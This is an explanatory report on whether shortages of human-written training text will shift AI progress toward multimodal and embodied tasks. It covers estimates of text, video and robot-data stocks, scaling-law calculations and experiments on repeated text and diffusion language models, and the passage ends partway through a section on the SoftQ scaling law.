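# Will AI progress shift from text and code toward multimodal and embodied tasks?

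## The claim and the steps it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code. They acquired most of their ability from human-written text, including web pages, books, news, scientific papers and software. For years developers improved them mainly by training larger models on more of this text, but its supply is finite. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Systems for embodied tasks control a physical body, such as a robot arm or a vehicle. The shift claim, held by some researchers and companies, is that limits on human-written text will move the largest AI gains from text and code to multimodal and embodied tasks.

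Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, write in *Beyond Language Modeling* that good text is "finite and approaching exhaustion", while the visual world offers an "endless stream of signal". They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the shortage of text and give no figure for the supply of video. Their experiments study how best to train one model on text and images together, and don't test whether text is running out. In the introduction, they also argue that text is a lossy summary of reality that leaves out geometry and physics, which would be a reason to use visual data even if text were unlimited. The Decoder emphasized the shortage in its headline, *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*.

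Companies that build video models and robots make a similar argument, but about a shortage of robot data. Germanidis, in *Runway*, an essay that his video-model company sponsored, contrasts limited robotics data with "practically infinite" video. *From Video to Action*, by the robot maker 1X, estimates that tasks people find simple require tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data, and proposes using internet video to avoid that requirement. This argument for video would be just as strong if text were plentiful.

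### What "shift" can mean

The shift could be in capability, with systems improving faster at video or robot tasks than at text and code. It could be in data, with developers drawing more of their new training material from video, sound or robot recordings. It could also be in effort, with money and staff moving to multimodal and embodied work.

One of these changes can happen without the others. A developer might add a lot of video to a model that people still use mainly for writing and programming, which would change the data but not the leading capabilities. Robots might improve quickly from a low base while most spending stays with chatbots. People also change fields for many reasons. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes researchers who left language models to build world models, which predict how a scene will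 change, often given an action. Louis Castricato, who quit his studies at Brown University to found a world-model company, said that fundamental research on language models was over and only applications remained. Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University pointed to the geometry and contact involved in picking up a mug. Both men were describing limits of language models rather than a shortage of text.

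### The five steps

In its causal form the shift claim depends on five steps:

1. Human-written text runs short, because demand for it grows faster than the usable stock.
2. Substitutes do not make up for it. The candidates are repetition of the same text, synthetic data (which a model or a simulator produces) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on its own attempts and an automatic check, such as a unit test or a proof checker, scores them.
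3. Other kinds of data are plentiful or growing fast.
4. Training on those data produces capability in multimodal or embodied tasks.
5. Developers redirect their effort because of the shortage, and not for some other reason.

The case for a text shortage rests on growth rates. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported estimates from Jaime Sevilla, director of the forecasting institute Epoch AI, that online data was growing by about 7% a year while the amount used for training was tripling. At those rates, a stock one hundred times the size of the largest training set would last less than five years. If the estimate of the stock were wrong by a factor of ten, the date it ran out would change by only a little over two years. A change in demand would matter much more, and demand for fresh text would weaken if the substitutes worked.

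If they do work, text and code keep improving and the claimed cause of the shift is absent, although robots may still get better for other reasons. The questions of whether there is enough other data and whether models can turn it into skill need separate answers for video and for robots, since video is abundant and recordings of robot actions are not. Even if all five steps hold, they don't establish the "largest" part of the claim, because progress in text could slow and still outpace progress in robotics.

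### Training a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are mostly short pieces of words. A tokenizer might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token more probable. Because the text itself supplies the correct next tokens, pretraining needs no human labels and can run over trillions of tokens. The loss measures the model's error on text outside the training set. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, so lower is better.

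Post-training adapts the pretrained model to tasks. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) lists the common methods, including training on worked examples, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Web text is used mainly for pretraining. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs problems and ways to check answers, which a shortage of web pages does not directly limit.

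### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss or performance changes with model size, data or compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

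L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite training data. The constants come from the fit.

The original constants were inaccurate, because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of the Chinchilla model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings. The model penalty comes to 0.082 and the data penalty to 0.075, for a loss of about 1.974. A model with that loss gives the true next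 token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric mean. Other sizes give the following:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with one hundred times Chinchilla's compute could train a model with 700 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. That would remove 56% of the avoidable loss (the part above E). If the developer had only 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the same compute could train a model with 7 trillion parameters, which would remove 42%. Training with ample compute but a fixed amount of distinct data is called data-constrained training. Extra compute still helps in this case, but with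 diminishing returns, and no model size takes the loss below 1.892.

The decimals are unreliable. The larger sizes lie far outside the range of the original experiments, and Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the formula errs by up to several percent when model size and data are badly out of balance, which is more than most of the differences in the table. The pattern is better supported. In their data, increasing model size and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Their corrected formula, which raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, still gives a floor below which the loss cannot fall when the amount of text is fixed.

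The formula also assumes that all the training text is new. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, restates a later version that discounts repeated tokens, whose value falls quickly. The formula does not cover skills that a model gains in post-training. Hong and Ren observe that equally rigorous laws are less established outside language. Forecasters therefore have firmer grounds for predicting how much a text shortage would hurt models than how much abundant video would improve them.

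### Images, video and robot actions

To turn an image into tokens, software cuts it into small patches and an encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel image typically yields 256 patches, in a 16 by 16 grid. Tong and colleagues sampled video at one frame per second. At that rate, with 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens. Sampling ten frames per second would give ten times as many, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The number of video tokens therefore depends heavily on the engineer's choices and is not directly comparable with the number of text tokens.

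The training task can also differ. Tong and colleagues used next-token prediction for text, but for images they mixed random noise into the tokens and trained the model to recover the clean picture. A model trained this way can start from pure noise and generate a new image or the next frame of a video.

A robot needs a policy, a rule that turns sensor input and a task into movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds this policy on top of a model that already handles images and text. Hong and Ren work through an open example, OpenVLA, which takes one camera image, as 256 patches, and a written instruction. It outputs seven tokens, which software decodes into seven numbers that control the arm and its gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Because each movement changes what the robot sees next, a small error can lead to situations its training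 data never covered. A chatbot that answers a single question doesn't face this problem in the same way.

OpenVLA learned its movements from recorded robot demonstrations and its knowledge of objects and words from the earlier training on images and text. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of that earlier training. A VLA can move a can of cola to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned to recognize the singer from web data and to move a can from robot data. But it fails when told to untie a shoelace if no robot recording contained that skill.

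Their alternative is a world-action model (WAM), a robot model that learns to predict future video and actions together. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that a world model alone is not a controller, because something must still choose what to do. DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, starts from a model that generates video. It takes in recent camera frames, an instruction and readings of the robot's joints, and it produces a short stretch of predicted video along with the movements that should bring it about. After the robot acts, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, which keeps errors from accumulating. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* justifies this approach on the grounds that the model underlying a VLA learns to describe the world, whereas a robot has to anticipate how the world will change.

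Neither design turns ordinary video into a robot demonstration. A demonstration pairs each camera image with the action the robot took at that moment. In teleoperation, for example, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer logs the commands. Even the robot's measured motion is an imperfect substitute for those commands. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) describes a large robot dataset, DROID, that stores the two separately. They differ, for instance, when a gripper is commanded to close completely around a cup. The gripper stops at the cup's surface, and the remaining distance it was commanded to travel determines how hard it squeezes. Video of the scene shows only where the fingers stopped.

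Video of people also introduces the embodiment gap, which is the difference in shape, movement and sensing between a human and a robot. *EgoInfinity* (2026) presents software that reconstructs hand and object motion from internet video. The reconstruction includes no touch data and does not guarantee exact fingertip placement or consistent forces. Methods that estimate robot actions from video are typically not accurate enough for delicate tasks, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026).

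Video can still help. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) finds a common pattern across the field, in which a large body of video teaches a model how scenes change and a smaller body of robot data links that knowledge to executable movements. Some WAMs can train directly on video without action labels, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains. The same survey warns that the leading video generators model physics poorly, and that realistic images don't show that a generator models it any better. It is still unknown how much robot data a given amount of video can replace.

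### What each kind of evidence can show

Estimates of data stocks are evidence about whether text will run short and whether other data are plentiful. They can show when consumption would reach the limit if its trend continued, but not whether developers would still need more text than is available by then.

Controlled experiments test substitutes for text and whether training on other kinds of data produces skill. Researchers can isolate the effect of the data by changing only the data and holding compute fixed. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones, and many report loss, which only indirectly indicates how useful a model is. Robot trials measure success at actual tasks, but usually with few repetitions on one or two robots.

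Benchmark scores track capability but rarely show which ingredient produced a gain. They also have no common unit, so a gain of ten percentage points on a programming test is not the same amount of progress as a gain of ten on a towel-folding test. Investment, hiring and acquisitions can show that effort has moved, but not why. The last step includes a claim about why, and the main evidence for it is what developers and investors say about their own reasons, often while raising money on the basis of those reasons.

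## Estimates of how much training data exists

The most detailed estimate of the text supply comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In a revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance that the text runs out between 2026 and 2032. Two findings by other researchers explain most of the change. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated sources such as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Models could also be trained on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

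### How the forecast works

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search results, because web pages can't be counted directly. They chose 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and looked up how many pages Google reported for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million pages, the index holds about 250 billion. Their median estimate was also 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the middle values give about 440 trillion tokens. When they ran the calculation over the full range of each input, the median was 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

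Much of this text is too poor to train on. Based on two filtering studies, "Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. The paper then multiplies the remaining amount by three to five, because models can train on the same text more than once. Using 20% and a factor of four, 510 trillion tokens becomes about 400 trillion. The paper's published estimate is around 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Perhaps 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text, and the rest come from counting repeated use.

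For demand they averaged two projections. One extends the growth in the training sets of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which was 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, that rate reaches 400 trillion in a little over four years. The other projection starts from compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the results of Hoffmann and colleagues imply that a fixed budget goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

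D = √(20C/6)

where D is the number of training tokens and C the number of operations. Because of the square root, a hundred times the compute calls for only ten times the text. The formula reaches 400 trillion tokens at about 5 × 10^28 operations, a level that Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the most capable model for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. Each token a model generates takes about two operations per parameter, so a company with many users saves money by training a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining. Raising the ratio fivefold on the same budget takes √5, or 2.2, times as much text. Demand for text grows by about that much in a year, so the date when training uses all the available text moves from 2028 to 2027. Raising the ratio a hundredfold takes ten times as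 much text and moves the date to 2025.

Developers train models on far more tokens than the formula gives. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train its largest Qwen3 model. For that much compute, the formula gives 4 trillion tokens, but Alibaba used 36 trillion.

### What developers have disclosed since

Epoch AI's database, which runs to August 2025, shows language datasets growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the forecast assumed. Epoch's current summary includes no newer estimate of the stock of text. The best figures for 2026 come from developers' own pages for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4, and from a technical report by Microsoft AI (2026).

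| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 trillion, with images |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | over 32 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | April 2026 | about 48 trillion, with images and sound |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | over 35 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 30 trillion |

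All of these are far below 300 trillion tokens. Apart from Xiaomi's total, which covers every stage of training, they have barely grown since April 2025. The counts mix human-generated and model-generated text. Microsoft describes its 30 trillion tokens as human-generated, so one company can assemble at least that much human-generated text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for a model by the American company Arcee, but The Decoder reports that other models generated more than 8 trillion of them, mostly by rewriting web pages.

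The one much larger figure is Epoch AI's 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of processor time for the training run but no token count, so the figure is an inference. It would also count any repeated text each time it was used in training. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so the table is best read as a lower limit on what the industry uses.

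The time left follows from the stock, the current size and the growth rate. Starting from Xiaomi's 48 trillion in April 2026, and ignoring the slow growth of the web itself, the years remaining are:

| Yearly growth in dataset size | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (Llama 3 to MiMo-V2.5) | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 2.4-fold (2024 forecast) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
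| 3.7-fold (Epoch AI's database) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The central case gives spring 2028, the same year as the original median. Starting instead from 150 trillion tokens in August 2025, growth of 2.4 times a year would have reached 300 trillion by mid-2026. An estimate based on compute is close to the central case. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase to 5 × 10^28 would take a little under three years.

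These dates assume that growth continues, which is in doubt because text totals have been flat for the past year. Good text may be scarcer than the forecast implies, which would support the claim that AI progress will shift toward multimodal and embodied tasks. Or developers may be getting more from using extra compute for other kinds of training, which would weaken that claim. The flat totals are consistent with either explanation.

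Villalobos and colleagues, who made the best-known forecast of a text shortage, estimated that once the available text is fully used, larger models could keep improving on a fixed 300 trillion tokens for another three to six years. They also expected synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training to overcome the shortage, so they did not predict that language models would stall.

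### Text outside the estimate

Elon Musk has said that AI has exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* objects that developers have drawn mostly on the public web, which is only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by dividing the amount on one site by that site's share of web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens imply a total of 3,000 trillion, while Reddit's 0.6 trillion imply 140 trillion, so the method is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Their average was 760 trillion. They estimated that private messages add more than 1,000 trillion.

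Training on all private messages would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, since demand grows so fast. In practice, developers could use much less of this text because rival companies hold it, people wrote it without expecting anyone to train on it, and a typical message is a few words long.

Licensed archives matter more for the quality of training data than for its volume. DeepSeek and Microsoft both report training on licensed data, but neither says how much. An archive of a million 100,000-word books would contain 125 billion tokens, or 0.4% of Microsoft's training set.

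Blocking crawlers, by contrast, reduces the amount of usable text. A site can use its robots.txt file to admit Google's search crawler but refuse crawlers that collect AI training data. Its pages then stay in Google's index, and so still count toward the 510 trillion tokens, but developers who respect the file can't use them. If sites blocked a quarter of the usable text this way, the date of full use would come four months sooner at the forecast's growth rate. Blocking half would bring it forward by more than nine months. These figures could understate the harm to models if the best-edited sites are the ones that block AI crawlers.

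### Images, video and sound

Villalobos and colleagues concluded that there are too few existing images and videos to prevent a shortage of training data, which is hard to reconcile with the "endless stream" of visual data that Tong and colleagues describe. Most of the disagreement comes from how much text an image or video is assumed to be worth as training data.

The estimate for images starts from the one or two trillion photographs that people take each year, many of which never leave a phone. An earlier study equated an image with at least three text tokens, and image encoders often use hundreds. The estimate uses about 30 tokens per image, so ten years of photographs equal roughly 300 trillion tokens. Counting 256 tokens per image, one for each patch, would raise the total to about 2,600 trillion.

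For video, they began with the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, or almost a trillion seconds a year. They assumed ten years at that rate, and they scaled up the result because YouTube has about 7% of internet traffic. That gives 135 trillion seconds of video. The total in tokens then depends on the value of one second:

| Tokens per second | Basis | Total video stock, in tokens |
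|---|---|---|
| 5 | Speech alone, at most | 680 trillion |
| 10 | Rate implied by the published total | 1,350 trillion |
| 30 | Rate stated in the paper | 4,050 trillion |
| 256 | One frame a second, 256 patches | 35,000 trillion |
| 2,560 | Ten frames a second, 256 patches | 350,000 trillion |

The paper's published total of 1,350 trillion tokens is a third of what its stated rate produces. That discrepancy is small compared with the range of estimates, which put the stock of video anywhere from slightly larger than the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text to almost 700 times larger. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a Chinese model, averages video frames in groups of four, which fits up to four times as much video into the same number of tokens. If every model did this, the world's stock of video, measured in tokens, would shrink by up to three quarters.

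Estimates for sound have the narrowest range when they count only the spoken words. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to at most four or five tokens a second. Even if someone were talking in every second of ten years of YouTube uploads, the transcripts would total 47 trillion tokens, about the size of Xiaomi's training set. Voice, music and background noise would add more tokens, and the number again depends on the encoder.

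One clear advantage of video is that people can easily make more of it. Factories produced 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all recorded for a year, they would capture about a thousand times the video now on the web. By contrast, ten million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### LeCun's comparison of a child and a text corpus

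In 2024 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for visual data by comparing the number of bytes in a text corpus with the number a child receives through the eyes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, contains 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that each of the roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves carries ten bytes a second. By that estimate, the child has received about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the corpus. In later talks he assumed one byte per second per fibre and a corpus of 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, which made the two totals about equal, near 10^14 bytes.

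The usual objection is that bytes do not measure useful information. A child's view barely changes from one moment to the next, and the child sees the same rooms and faces for hours. At 30 tokens per second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues give for video, those 16,000 hours come to 1.7 billion tokens. That is almost 6,000 times smaller than the 10-trillion-token corpus, whereas LeCun's first count made the child's visual experience 50 times larger. LeCun replies that repetition helps, because a learner can find structure only in data whose parts can be predicted from one another.

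His figures are stronger evidence about learning methods than about the supply of data. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in about half an hour. If a machine could learn from video as efficiently as a child does, it would need very little of the existing video.

### The 100,000-year gap in robot data

Much less training data exists for robots than for models trained on text and images. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings. Goldberg's estimate is close to the reading time for Llama 3's training data. Its 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, which would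 take 91,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep.

Goldberg said that gathering enough data for a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years at current collection rates. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he explained that eight hours of teleoperation yield only eight hours of data. Companies can collect more data in the same time by hiring more operators. The largest collections of 2026 contain between 100,000 and 1 million hours of robot recordings or footage of people at work.

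| Dataset | Length in years | Gap in time, against 100,000 years | Gap in tokens, against 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset, August 2025 | 1 | 100,000-fold | 1,900-fold |
| 100,000 hours | 11 | 8,800-fold | 160-fold |
| 1 million hours | 114 | 880-fold | 16-fold |

The last column counts one camera frame per second at 256 tokens. The size of the gap depends a lot on whether data is measured by time or by tokens, because a year of reading yields about 160 million tokens, while a year of video at that rate yields 8 billion. Human video closes less of the gap than its length suggests, because it doesn't include motion commands.

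Closing the whole gap by teleoperation would take 876 million hours (100,000 years) of recording, or about 440,000 people working full time for a year. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that would cost $22 billion, excluding the robots. This is a very large sum for a robotics company, but it means the main obstacles are money and organisation rather than time. If the largest collections grew tenfold a year from 1 million hours, they would reach 876 million hours in about three years.

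### Quantity and skill

More training data does not always make a better model. In one of the studies behind Epoch AI's quality adjustment, researchers got their best results after discarding half of a web text dataset they had already filtered and deduplicated. Astronomy and genomics archives would come to about 10^18 tokens if all their data were counted, a thousand times the stock of text or video, but they are noisy and highly repetitive, and it is unclear how much a language model could learn from them. The amount a model learns from each token also changes as training methods improve. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 2.5-fold a year, partly by making better use of data.

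The variety of robot training data matters as much as its volume. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, has recorded 22 years of robot data while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is much longer than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but the job and setting were much the same throughout. Goldberg expects such data to help with related tasks like stacking packages, while a general-purpose robot would need recordings of many different tasks, objects and places.

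## Experiments on repeated and synthetic text

A shortage of new text matters less if developers can get more out of the text they already have. They can train on it repeatedly, change the training method so a model learns more from each pass, or have models write additional text. Most experiments measure these methods' effect on loss, and several also estimate how much extra human text would have had the same effect.

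### Repeating the same text

An epoch is one pass through a dataset, and most large language models once trained for only one. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated data hurts performance. In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

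They extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues by replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number, which is the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The formula gives these values:

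| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| unlimited | 16 |

The 300-trillion-token estimate of usable text, which counts each token three to five times, therefore allows for only the first few epochs.

A model trained for more and more epochs on the same text eventually starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is known as overfitting. In the formula, extra epochs never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that it underestimated the loss of runs that overfit.

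Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with runs on new text. In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens, and tokens in later epochs were worth less. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, a result the effective-data formula cannot predict.

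The best number of epochs also depended on model size. With 1 billion distinct tokens, it was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters but only 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the amount of distinct text grew in step with the model. A developer whose models keep growing while the stock of text does not will therefore benefit from fewer epochs of training with each new model. However, Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and other experiments show that the recipe matters a great deal.

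### Unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. With standard settings, training for more epochs and adding parameters both led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

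The main remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so makes it harder for the model to memorize passages. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in size, towards a limit of 3.43. The best loss with standard weight decay was about 3.75.

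They lowered the limit further with ensembles, training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. The projected limit for very large ensembles of very large models was 3.17. They estimated by extrapolation that the standard approach would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit for a single model and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for ensembles. Among the models they trained, it would need 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five.

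Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process each request. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models generate text and trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They report an even larger saving, of 17.5 times, in a test on mathematics. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, against 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. But the single model used settings from an earlier study. Reducing only the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, raised the score of the 4-billion-token run from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might have helped the comparison model too, so the saving from ensembles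 and repetition alone is probably smaller.

### The claim for diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model is given a passage with a random share of its tokens hidden and predicts the hidden ones from the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. Different tokens are hidden each time, so the same passage gives the model a new prediction task in every epoch.

In 2025 two groups concluded that diffusion models learn much better from scarce text than next-token models do. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, next-token models did best after 50 epochs and diffusion models after 500. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 15 for next-token models.

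Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens roughly matched a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each type on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the next-token model on coding benchmarks. However, diffusion models needed over 100 times as much training compute to reach their best performance.

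Both groups used the standard weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay. They trained on 100 million distinct tokens of web text and obtained these losses:

| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, standard weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
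| Diffusion, standard weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

At 257 million parameters, the next-token model's loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42. That raises the geometric mean of the probability it gives the true next token from about 2.1% to 3.3%. The diffusion model's lead of 0.28 disappeared. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the next-token model's lower loss doesn't show that next-token models are better.

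Weight decay may not explain the whole drop, because the improved next-token model at this size also used a learning rate five times higher and trained for 16 epochs instead of 8. Xu and colleagues changed only the weight decay for the diffusion model, which lowered its loss by 0.12. Tuning it as carefully as the next-token model might lower the loss further. Even so, most of the advantage reported for diffusion in 2025 came from comparing it with a poorly tuned next-token model.

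### Masked inputs

Part of the idea behind diffusion holds up in this test. In an ablation in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), an ordinary next-token model trained on partly hidden text did almost exactly as well as a full diffusion model. Xu and colleagues tested whether hiding tokens still helps with strong weight decay. At each training step, their model processed a clean passage and a copy with up to half of its tokens hidden, and predicted the next token in both. It was trained to minimize the loss on the clean passage plus 0.4 times the loss on the partly hidden copy. The resulting model generates text in the usual way, so the method adds computation only during training.

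Masking inputs lowered the loss in every matched run, across models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The average reduction grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest. With 200 million to 400 million distinct tokens, masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Masking may help because a model can memorize a passage by relying on incidental details, such as a rare name, and hiding some of those details forces it to use more general patterns.

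Benchmark results are weaker evidence. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions where guessing gives 50%, the largest model scored 55% with masked inputs and 45% without. Differences on the other tests were small and mixed. Loss also has limitations, as Ni and colleagues found that next-token models could keep improving on benchmarks after their loss on unseen text had started to rise. Loss heavily penalizes confident errors, so it can rise when a model becomes overconfident, even while the model gets better at ranking the right answer above the wrong ones.

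### Why the additive scaling law fails

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a penalty for limited model size to a separate penalty for limited data, so increasing the number of distinct tokens from 100 million to 400 million should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text and found that the improvement grew with model size. Small models lack the capacity to use the extra text that larger ones can learn from.

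Their alternative, SoftQ, raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, as the corrected formula of Videau and colleagues does:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens, and E, A, B, α and ρ are fitted constants. The first term in the brackets is large when the model is too small, and the second is large when text is scarce. Because the outer power applies to their sum, the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. When ρ is high, the larger term determines almost the entire loss, so reducing the smaller one has little effect.

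When fitted to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the loss at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive law and 0.033 for a version of the law of Muennighoff and colleagues. SoftQ also gave the best fit to the earlier experiments of Kim and colleagues. The additive law therefore understates how much a text shortage holds back the largest models.

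SoftQ cannot forecast the loss of leading models, however. For an unlimited model size, the fitted curve is

L = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

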